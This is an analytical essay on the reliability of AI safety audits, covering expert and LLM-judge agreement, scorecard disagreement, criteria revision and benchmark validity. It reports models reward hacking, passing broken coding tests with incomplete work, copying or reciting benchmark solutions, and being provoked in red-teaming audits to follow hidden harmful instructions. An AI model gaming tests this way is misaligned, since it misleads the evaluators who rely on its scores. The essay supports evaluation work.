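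The experts' disagreement is too consistent to be explained by random slips. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. Expert A used 3, 4 and 5, and in 163 of the 170 cases where A gave a 4, C gave a 2. This gap is probably the main reason alpha is negative, which means that two scores for the same answer tended to differ more than two scores picked at random from the full set.

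In interviews afterwards, Expert C said an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The experts' general approaches differed too. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and Expert C emphasised whether an answer would suit people from different cultures. Jafari and colleagues regard all three as legitimate ways to practise psychiatry.

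The experts also disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

The evidence doesn't fully support Jafari and colleagues' conclusion that better calibration couldn't remove the disagreement. C's rule about reminders is simple enough to write into an anchor, and nobody tested whether longer practice would have helped. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed with themselves. The paper is also inconsistent about the two harm factors. It describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but later treats C's high harm scores as a sign that C found the answers more dangerous.

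Agreement can also be low outside AI. Jafari and colleagues note that in field trials of the DSM-5, psychiatry's diagnostic manual, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. There is no obvious reason to expect a panel of AI safety experts to agree more than three psychiatrists with shared training and a detailed scale.

### When to publish the disagreement

Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives 3, a score neither would defend. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging in such a case is a policy choice, because it determines which mistakes a system makes and who suffers from them.

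How an auditor should handle disagreement between experts depends on its cause. If an expert missed a log entry, the experts can resolve the difference by discussing it, and if an anchor is ambiguous, it can be rewritten. But experts may agree on the facts and the wording and still give different scores because, for example, one demands stronger evidence before accepting that a filter is safe. More discussion is then likely to make someone give in without resolving the disagreement, so the audit should publish each score with the principle behind it.

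Experts can find a principle to justify a score they have already given, so Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their approach before scoring. An auditor can then check whether that approach explains the scores. If an expert who declared a strict standard of evidence scores below the others only on criteria where evidence is thin, the standard probably explains the gap. An expert who scores lower on everything may simply be harsh. If the gap appears for only one developer, the auditor should suspect that the scores reflect a value-laden impression of that developer.

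Publishing a range of scores causes problems because a regulator can't half-approve a release and a developer will quote the most favourable score. One solution is to work out the verdict under each principle. If the experts' scores are 3 and 4 and the threshold is 2, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If their scores are 1 and 3, the auditor should say that the verdict depends on a value choice and state who has the authority to make it. Jafari and colleagues would also treat strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious use of a system or closer human review.

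### How much agreement is enough

Averaging makes sense only for criteria on which the panel agrees reasonably well, and researchers mostly use existing scales to decide what counts as reasonable agreement. On the most popular scale in AI evaluation, by the statisticians Landis and Koch, a kappa above 0.21 is "fair", above 0.41 "moderate" and above 0.61 "substantial". Dana and Omar's 0.375 would count as fair. An ICC of the same size would be poor under Domenic Cicchetti's guidelines, which Jafari and colleagues use. Krippendorff advises against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67.

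Caban objects that the Landis–Koch scale came from behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation, and calls it a "category error" to use the scale to test whether AI judges are acceptable. Caban instead suggests an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a model may be released or complies with the law. Matching the threshold to the consequences is sensible, but these numbers are also conventions. The 0.67 threshold comes from Krippendorff, and Caban presents the other two as proposals.

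An auditor can get a better answer by starting from the decision. If the panel's average scores have a standard deviation of $s$ across developers and a reliability of $\rho_n$, the standard error of one developer's score is

$$s\sqrt{1-\rho_n}.$$

With $s = 0.8$ grade points and a reliability of 0.82, the standard error is 0.34. If the errors for two developers are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 0.48. The auditor therefore needs a gap of about 0.94 to be 95% confident that it is real. The panel would need a reliability of 0.95 to trust a gap of half a grade. By this test, Caban's 0.80 is too low to rank developers whose scores are close, but 0.67 might be enough to judge a developer that falls far below the standard.

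When a panel misses the threshold, Caban advises concluding that nobody has specified the property well enough, rather than lowering the threshold. In Caban's example of the three psychiatrists, a more specific anchor for boundaries, requiring an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI, would almost certainly have raised agreement. But it would have done so by building in C's view, so whoever wrote the anchor would have made the value choice in place of the panel. That can be acceptable if the auditors declare it.

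### Language models as scorers

Expert panels are expensive, so many evaluators let language models do the scoring. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri, a tool in which an "auditor" model invents a situation to provoke bad behaviour from the model under test, and a "judge" model grades the result. They averaged the scores of three judges from different companies: GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3. Besides the behaviour, the judges graded how realistic each situation was. Krippendorff's alpha was very different for the two tasks:

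| What the auditor tried to provoke | Alpha, behaviour | Alpha, realism |
|---|---|---|
| Following harmful instructions hidden among ordinary tasks | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Making a program's checks pass without doing the work ("reward hacking") | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Approving a faulty code change under pressure from a user | 0.75 | −0.04 |

Only the 0.75 would meet Caban's threshold for scoring safety, and none of the values would be high enough to base a release decision on. MiniMax M2.5 was the outlier on the panel. On behaviour, its rank correlations with the other two models ranged from 0.60 to 0.73, while those between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were around 0.9.

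Slater and colleagues attribute the low reliability values for realism to the narrow range of most scores rather than to poor judging. Even good raters can have low reliability, because it depends on how much the cases differ. If the raters' errors have a variance of 0.25, reliability is 0.80 when the cases have a variance of 1, but only 0.17 when they have a variance of 0.05. A human panel rating five about equally careful developers would have the same problem.

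The narrow band may not fully explain the low alpha. Average realism varied most in the reward hacking audits, but alpha for the three judges was still only 0.15 there, even though GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked the situations fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.68. The typical gap between the judges' scores, in points, would help show how seriously they disagreed.

Agreement among models doesn't show that experts would agree with them, and Slater and colleagues had no human judges. Caban cites a comparison by Gurram in which two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them at 0.567 and a group of three models at 0.432, so using more models didn't guarantee a better match. Running one model several times shows only whether its scores are consistent.

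Models may do better on questions with a definite answer. Caban and three language models independently coded the 55 surveyed papers. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.834 on which agreement statistic a paper reported, which anyone can look up, but only 0.536 on whether that statistic suited the study's design. The models also had to quote the sentence behind each answer, and 8–10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper. An auditor who uses a model to collect facts should at least check automatically that its quotations appear in the source.

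An audit can be unreliable even when its judges are reliable. In one pairing of models, Slater and colleagues gave the auditor a related benchmark's abstract and records of how the tested model had behaved on that benchmark. The average score for reward hacking rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10, although the judges and the tested model were the same. In a follow-up experiment, giving the auditor only the abstract produced most of the effect. Two audit teams using the same judges could therefore reach very different findings about the same model.

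### Why scorecards disagree about the same companies

Published scorecards also disagree on how companies compare. SaferAI gave Meta's safety framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%. According to Stelling and colleagues, AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the AI Safety Index also rates Google DeepMind higher than Meta.

SaferAI's one-point gap is too small to mean much. If a scorer raises a company from 25% to 50% on a criterion weighted as heavily as the one for a board risk committee, the company's total rises by about 0.6 points, so two such changes could reverse the order. Readers can't tell how likely that is, because Stelling and colleagues say only that the remaining disagreements were "minimal".

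Few other scorecards give readers more evidence of reliability. The individual grades behind the AI Safety Index are confidential, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues' 2023 review has no published agreement rate. Wang and colleagues report a raw agreement rate of 75.6%. Navaie reports 83% agreement and a weighted kappa of 0.79, but for a rubric that grades research papers, not developers. The two coders overlapped on only three papers and 24 scores, and Navaie presents the result as a sign that other people can use the rubric, not as proof that it is reliable.

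Chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference as large as the one between 21% and 5%. Investors have faced a similar puzzle with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six rating agencies by sorting what they assessed into common categories. They traced the agencies' disagreements to three sources:

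- Scope: the agencies include different categories.
- Measurement: they assess the same category differently.
- Weight: they give the same categories different importance.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect in the agencies' scores for specific categories.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the AI scorecards mainly to scope. SaferAI assessed only the frameworks, while the other two scorecards also covered things like safety research and model cards. Differences in measurement may also have contributed. SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down for discretionary wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which another scorer might accept as honest about an uncertain future.

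SaferAI's published scores make it possible to test the effect of weight:

| Group of criteria | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 22% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 27% | 21% |
| Treating risks | 20% | 27% |
| Governance | 15% | 11% |

SaferAI weights the four groups equally, which puts Meta one point ahead. If treating risks counted for 40% and each of the others for 20%, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.6% to 21.0%. So weights alone can reverse the order. But no weighting of these groups could take Meta below 15%, its lowest score in the table, so this kind of reweighting can't account for AI Lab Watch's 5%. (The percentages aren't strictly comparable anyway, because 20% on one scorecard may be harder to earn than 20% on the other.)

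Stelling and colleagues argue that the scorecards complement one another because they measure different aspects of safety. That is fair if the scores differ mainly because the scorecards cover different things, but in the ESG study more than half of the divergence came from agencies assessing the same category differently. The proportions may not be the same for a dozen AI companies. To find out, someone would have to sort the items from every scorecard into common categories and compare the scores within each. SaferAI has published a score for every criterion, but the AI Safety Index's reviewers grade whole domains, so scores could only be compared with the Index by domain.

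Better criteria may not make the scorecards agree. Berg (2025), in a later piece also called *Aggregate Confusion*, argues that ESG ratings will keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome. A credit rating predicts whether a borrower will repay, and the lender eventually finds out. Safety scorecards also lack an outcome that could show which of them was right about Meta. Until they have one, the choice between them depends on the reader's question. SaferAI's score is the better starting point for learning what Meta has committed to in its framework, while the other two are more informative about its broader safety practices.

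## Revising the criteria while the audit is under way

Experts learn what a criterion means by applying it, so a panel may come to disagree with its own earlier scores. An auditor who forbids all changes to the criteria keeps every mistake in the first draft, but if the auditor allows any change at any time, nobody can be sure that the criteria weren't adjusted to suit a particular company.

### Criteria drift

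The best-known study of this problem comes from software testing. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers use EvalGen, a tool for checking language model output. In the standard task, a model picked out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets. The developers marked some of its answers good or bad and chose the criteria for automatically checking the rest.

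The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they discovered some of those criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues used the term "criteria drift" for the change in a rater's understanding of the criteria that comes from applying them to cases. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they met a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to pass an answer if most of its entities were proper nouns. Another participant said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" when unsure how to treat names taken from hashtags.

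One developer twice failed an answer that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. An expert on an audit panel could do the same, and the scores would look reliable but no longer reflect what the expert thought. In the proper-noun case, by contrast, the two developers lowered their standard to fit what the model produced. Experts who have read a dozen weak safety frameworks may similarly start to be impressed by half-measures.

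Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, and compare them to legal standards that courts keep refining as new cases arrive. Their study can't show this, since each developer had at most 40 minutes with the tool. But teachers also often update a marking scheme when they see which errors are common, and then have to regrade the earlier work.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared the criteria people wrote before and after reading AI answers about nutrition and mathematics. After reading the answers, experts often added criteria that caught real faults. One dietitian read an answer that recommended the paleo diet for weight loss and added a rule against it. But the experts also began to ask for things that the answers already did well. The dietitians had no criteria about layout beforehand and an average of 1.4 afterwards, some of them prompted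 by neatly formatted answers. Auditors have a similar reason to write a first version of their criteria before reading the developers' documents, because after reading them it's harder to notice what every developer has left out.

Auditors can safely let the criteria drift somewhat during a pilot. Participants in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a study of another scoring tool, first checked its criteria against individual cases. They seldom deleted any, and they based later refinements on the criteria they had checked. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) followed 15 people as they refined criteria and found that a common change was to make a criterion more specific. An auditor can make many such changes before the first official score.

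Scores can change even when the criteria stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that they would see it again. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating rose by 0.44, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. Individual ratings were much less stable than the average. The intraclass correlation between the two rounds was only 0.59, and one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before it could confidently be read as a real change of mind. Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence that experts are inconsistent than that they drift in one direction.

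The repeated idea also served as a check on progress. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the researchers' first ratings, and its new ideas seemed to score better. The improvement disappeared once they adjusted for the shift in the repeated idea's ratings. An auditor can do the same by slipping an old case file in among the new ones. If a developer's score has risen two points since last year and the panel now rates the old file one point higher, about half of the developer's improvement probably comes from the panel rating more generously.

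### Good and bad reasons for a change

People propose revisions for four main reasons, and each calls for a different response:

| Reason | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A criterion is ambiguous | Experts can't tell whether a company that publishes its weights has any "safeguards" to switch off | Clarify the wording and re-score every developer |
| The evidence shows a gap | Testers had the right model, but their contract stopped them from reporting what they found | Add a criterion if the auditor can get the same evidence from every developer, or else save it for the next audit |
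| The audited policy changes | A developer publishes a new safety framework halfway through the audit | Keep the criterion and score the new framework against it |
| Someone dislikes the result | A funder is surprised that a company it admires came fifth | Keep the criterion |

Someone who dislikes a result will rarely say so. They will look for an ambiguity in the criteria instead, and they may find a real one. An odd result is sometimes a good reason to look for mistakes. If a company that has never allowed outside testing gets full marks for tester access, something has probably gone wrong. Such a result can justify checking the criterion, but changing it requires a reason that would hold whichever companies gained or lost by the change.

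An outsider can look for signs that an auditor changed a criterion to suit the result. One is a date showing that the auditor proposed the change after the totals were known. Another is that the auditor fixed a problem in only some of the criteria it affects. For example, "adequate" may be too vague in four criteria, but the auditor clarifies it only in the one that hurts a favoured developer.

The direction of the changes matters too. If each revision were equally likely to help or hurt a developer, eight or more out of ten would help it only about 5% of the time. Such a result would be a good reason to read the justifications closely, but it wouldn't prove bias, because a first draft written with one kind of company in mind may contain several mistakes that all hurt another kind.

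### A procedure for revising criteria

An outsider can only look for these signs if the auditor keeps the right records. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the first version after the pilot, and deposit a dated copy with someone outside the audit.
2. Log every proposed change before anyone calculates its effect on the scores. The entry gives the exact new wording, the reason, who asked for it and the case that prompted it.
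3. Have someone who hasn't seen the scores or rankings approve or reject the change.
4. Re-score every developer on the revised criterion, including those whose scores nobody had questioned.
5. Publish the results under both versions, along with the log.

The log stops people from trying several wordings and keeping the one that gives the ranking they want. It can't make the proposer impartial, since the proposer has usually just scored the case that caused the trouble. Removing the names may not hide which developer a case concerns, so it also helps to add an invented case in which the new wording would hurt the same developer it helps in the real case.

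An approver who hasn't seen the scores can't tell whether a revision works in practice. *RubricArmor* (2026), which uses language models to write and repair scoring criteria, shows its reviewing model how the same answer fared under the old and new criteria. It warns the model that a changed verdict doesn't prove that the repair works, and instructs it to reject changes that would exclude valid answers. An audit can combine the benefits of both approaches by using two people. The first decides, without seeing any scores, whether the change is justified. The second then compares the old and new scores to check that the revision fixed the stated problem without creating another.

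Re-scoring takes time, so the audit also needs a final date for revisions, after which proposals wait for the next edition. Auditors who apply criteria set by law can't rewrite a phrase such as "substantially complied", but they can log and publish each change in how they interpret it.

### A worked example

Suppose a scorecard has four equally weighted criteria and a percentage scale like SaferAI's. The third criterion is "commits to an outside audit". Developer A's framework says the company may commission one, while developer B's promises one without giving a date. During scoring, an expert proposes changing the criterion to "has completed an outside audit". A has hired an auditor who hasn't started work, and B has completed an audit but published only a summary.

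| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original version | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| B, original version | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 43.75 |
| A, revised version | 75 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 46.25 |
| B, revised version | 50 | 50 | 75 | 25 | 50 |

A led by 6.25 points and now trails by 3.75, although neither company has done anything differently.

A good argument for the revision is that a completed audit is better evidence of outside scrutiny than a promise, which a company can break. But the revision changes what is assessed, from what a developer has written to what it has done, so it is more than a clarification. If the scorecard assesses only published commitments, as SaferAI's does, the new criterion doesn't belong there. A could also fairly complain that it prepared for one criterion and was then judged on another. Even a blind approver should probably reject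 the change as a replacement for the old criterion, though the completed audit may deserve its own criterion.

Adding a criterion doesn't settle the ranking, because somebody has to choose its weight. If the promise and the completed audit each count for half of the third criterion, A scores 17.5 on it and B scores 62.5, and A leads overall by 48.1 to 46.9. B overtakes A once the completed audit counts for more than 62.5% of that criterion. If the completed audit instead becomes a fifth criterion with the same weight as the others, B leads by 50 to 42.

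An auditor who published only the last version of the scorecard would hide how much the ranking of A and B depends on a choice made late in the audit. The scorecard does not support an overall ranking of the two. The auditor can still report that B has completed an outside audit and A hasn't, which may be more useful to a regulator than either total score.

### How published scorecards handle revisions

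SaferAI kept its 65 criteria fixed while the frameworks changed. When a company updated its framework during the study, Stelling and colleagues re-scored the affected criteria and then checked the other companies' scores for consistency. They did not score the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy because it appeared after their assessment period. SaferAI made a larger change between editions when it stopped counting research papers, which its 2024 ratings had included along with all other public documents. A company's score may therefore have fallen in the later study simply because its good research no longer counted.

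The AI Safety Index has changed less. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute kept 35 items from the previous edition and added two, on military use and on how companies respond to major safety incidents. It wanted a fuller record of real-world harm and of AI in life-and-death settings. Both additions are reasonable, but they now make up two of the nine items in the Current Harms domain. The published trends still compare each company's overall grade with its previous one, and the new items have no separate scores, so readers can't tell how a company would have done on the old list.

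The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows the effects of changing almost all the criteria. It scores companies on how much they disclose about their main AI model, using 100 yes-or-no indicators that cover the resources used to build it, the model itself, and its use after release. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced the scheme, warned that later editions would adjust the indicators as the field evolved.

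The second edition kept the same 100 indicators but changed how evidence was collected. Companies now submitted reports, which could include information they had never published before. On average, each company disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Much of that rise came from the change in method, so keeping the criteria stable isn't enough for a fair comparison over time.

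For the third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, kept only nine indicators unchanged. They derived 36 from old ones by modifying, splitting or merging them, and wrote 55 new ones. They explained the main reasons:

- Some old indicators were too easy. A company could earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", so the new version asks which capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.
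- Others were unclear. The old standard for whether outsiders could reproduce a test was vague, so the new one requires the company to release its code and prompts.
- The field had moved on, and the old list didn't cover subjects such as training data written by other AI models.
- Some demands were unrealistic. Companies now have to name only their five largest data sources of each type, and can earn a point by explaining that another firm holds the missing information.

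The last of these came partly from talks with the companies being scored. The companies may well have been right, since a developer that rents computers can't always find out how much energy those computers used. But companies also have an interest in easier indicators, so a log should record who asked for each change.

Wan and colleagues rightly designed the indicators and had outside experts review them before scoring began. Two team members then independently scored all 1,300 pairs of company and indicator, and agreed on 89.4%, up from about 85% in the earlier editions. More precise indicators may have raised agreement, though lower scores also increase the agreement expected by chance.

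Next, each company received its draft scores and had a week to start responding. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points to 40.69. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. The Index is partly meant to persuade companies to disclose more, so these gains don't mean that the first scores were careless. But the process favours companies whose staff have time to reply. An audit should let developers correct the facts in the same way, but treat any objection to the wording of a criterion as a proposed revision that must go through the log.

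The average score fell from 58 to 40, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the industry's progress on transparency has deteriorated. The averages alone can't support this, because the indicators became stricter and the group of companies changed. Comparing the same companies across both years corrects for the change in the group but not for the stricter indicators. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, but Amazon's fell by only 2, and the stricter indicators could explain some of each fall. Specific disclosures are better evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, which is a step back under any version of the Index.

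### When a developer moves its own standard

A developer can also change the policy that the audit examines. In February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework that had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published roadmaps and on risk reports, in which the developer uses evidence to argue that its models pose a stated level of risk.

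The Future of Life Institute called on Anthropic to reverse the change. Its reviewers also criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally, and their comments included a complaint about a "moving goalpost". The institute organised the statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence, so it isn't neutral about pauses. But people who don't support a ban can share its objection, because a promise to stop is most valuable when it is hardest to keep, and that is when the new condition is most likely to release the company from it.

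Anthropic's case, as Semafor's headline suggests, is about the drawbacks of slowing down in a race. A company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to less careful rivals, leaving the world no safer. Anthropic has since endorsed the option of a pause, but according to the institute, only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms everyone can verify. That position is coherent, but if every developer adopts it, nobody will stop first. The condition is also harder to audit than the old pledge, because somebody has to judge how large a lead is "significant".

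If the criterion is "commits to halt development when safeguards are inadequate", the auditor should keep it unchanged and score both versions of the policy against it. Readers can then see that the commitment became weaker and judge the reasons for themselves, so the auditor doesn't have to decide who is right about the AI race.

A criterion such as "the developer followed its own framework" is riskier, because a company can improve its score by promising less. Some laws create the same incentive. As Stelling and colleagues note, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, so a vaguer framework is also a cheaper one to live with. The auditor should therefore check each decision against the version in force on that day, and score any weakening of the framework separately. (METR has likewise reviewed two versions of a report separately.)

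It can be hard to tell whether a company is weakening a framework or correcting a mistake in it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. The thresholds may have been badly chosen, or xAI may have removed them because its model had crossed them. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right unless companies publish change logs with reasons. A useful log would also list past decisions that would have been different under the new rules.

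### Stable criteria or current ones

Stable criteria let readers see whether a developer is improving, and they make it harder to adjust the test to suit a company. But they go out of date. A scorecard that still gave points for describing a model as capable of "text generation" would be easy to compare with earlier years but of little use. Companies also learn which items on a fixed list earn points, and can improve on those while neglecting everything else.

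A sensible compromise is to keep a core of unchanged criteria and revise the rest between editions. The core has to be large enough that one new disclosure doesn't change a company's score too much. With only the nine indicators that survived in the Transparency Index, a single disclosure would move the core score by 11 points out of 100. The core should also cover every main part of the scorecard, or it will show progress only on the subjects that needed no revision.

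Auditors can also re-score last year's evidence for a few developers under the new criteria to see how much of a change in scores comes from the criteria. Re-scoring old case files under the old criteria shows how much comes from the panel, but one file isn't enough. If experts are as inconsistent as the Duke University researchers whom Zhang and colleagues studied, and their errors are independent, auditors who have a panel of seven re-score one file can detect an average shift only if it exceeds about 1.7 points out of 10. With four files, the threshold is about 0.8 points, so auditors could detect a one-point shift in the panel's standards.

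## Checking what a measurable indicator measures

A count of days doesn't get more generous from one year to the next, as a panel can. But an auditor who replaces a vague criterion with a count may get a precise answer to a different question. Before relying on an indicator, the auditor should ask five things:

1. Does a second team that follows the procedure get nearly the same value?
2. Does the value track the safety property?
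3. Is there room left on the scale for a better or worse model to get a different value?
4. Can the developer improve the value without making anything safer?
5. Does the model behave differently when someone tests it?

Repeatability comes first because a number that changes with each repeat measurement can't track anything. The last question applies only to indicators of a model's behaviour.

### Repeatability

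The time horizon published by METR is probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR runs each model on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a human $t$ hours and the model's horizon is $h$ hours, the curve has this form:

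$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

The parameter $b$ sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half, and with $b = 1$, a task twice as long as $h$ has a 27% chance of success.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models after enlarging its set of tasks and changing its testing software. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. This is encouraging, but the same organisation made both measurements, and new estimates can easily fall within wide intervals. METR didn't re-estimate the horizons of the other 19 models on its old list, partly because some were no longer available, so a later auditor may be unable to repeat a measurement.

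The procedure also has to specify the harness, meaning the tools, instructions and memory that surround the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute. When the institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Two teams with different budgets could report very different values for the same model. Using the same budget prevents this, but someone still has to judge whether a real attacker would use more tokens.

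### Construct validity

A repeatable number can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score gives evidence about the property it is supposed to represent. The term comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a "construct" such as personality directly. Auditors have the same difficulty with "safety". They can look for four kinds of evidence:

- Coverage: the test includes every important part of the property.
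- Prediction: the score predicts what happens in real use.
- Agreement: the score goes up and down with other measures of the same property.
- Separation: the score doesn't mainly follow some other property.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, measure what they are meant to measure. This property is called construct validity. Their 29 expert reviewers covered 445 benchmarks in papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, for example that of "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to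 compare results.

Missing evidence doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid, but it means the auditor has to check. The faults can be subtle. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a no-calculator mathematics exam. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

Checking whether an indicator measures what it is meant to measure also takes expert judgement. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers in the study, and their average agreement beyond chance was 0.524, which is moderate at best.

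Work since that review has found similar problems. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly still report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Caban cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven of them. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks, so an agent with no ability could score 38% there.

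Gaps in coverage may be the most serious problem for a safety audit. Caban also cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with a list of capabilities relevant to European regulation. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers and testers have private tests for some of these capabilities, but an auditor who relied only on public benchmarks would have no measurements of any of the three.

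### Two coding benchmarks that failed an audit

Sometimes experts have to examine a benchmark in detail to learn what it measures. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from public software projects. For each problem, a model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, which must then pass hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. It became a standard measure of autonomous programming, a capability OpenAI tracks under its safety framework.

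OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the benchmark, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Many tests rejected correct repairs, including one that required a function named exactly "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description.

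The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model can solve them legitimately, the highest legitimate score is about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, which leaves about 3 points to gain instead of the apparent 19.

Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could recite the original fix or the wording of certain problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning shows that it remembered a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the problem description left out. Faulty tests lowered scores and leaked answers raised them, and nobody could tell from the pass rate alone how large either effect was.

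OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a human reviewer judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%). Engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249 (34.1%). By the engineers' count, 65.9% of the tasks were sound, but the best model had passed 80.3%, so at least 14% of the benchmark must have consisted of broken tasks that the model passed anyway. Some of the tests were too weak to catch incomplete work. Models could also pass by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

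OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral judge of them. But it published examples that readers can check, and the faults affected its rivals' scores as well as its own. Both audits started from problems that already looked suspicious, so neither gives an error rate for the remaining problems. Safety work can also come to rely on faulty measurements. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, had added the newer benchmark to its public dashboard, partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

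### Room on the scale

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model was clearly better than its predecessors, but nobody could say by how much.

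Small analytical choices also matter more near the top of a scale. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in fitting its curve. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newer results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful.

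These tasks respond to Witkin's old criticism, in *Against the METR graph*, that software scored all of the original tasks, which left little room for open-ended work or value judgements. When researchers score the designs instead, part of the measurement becomes a set of expert ratings. An auditor would then need to know how well those researchers agree, as with any panel.

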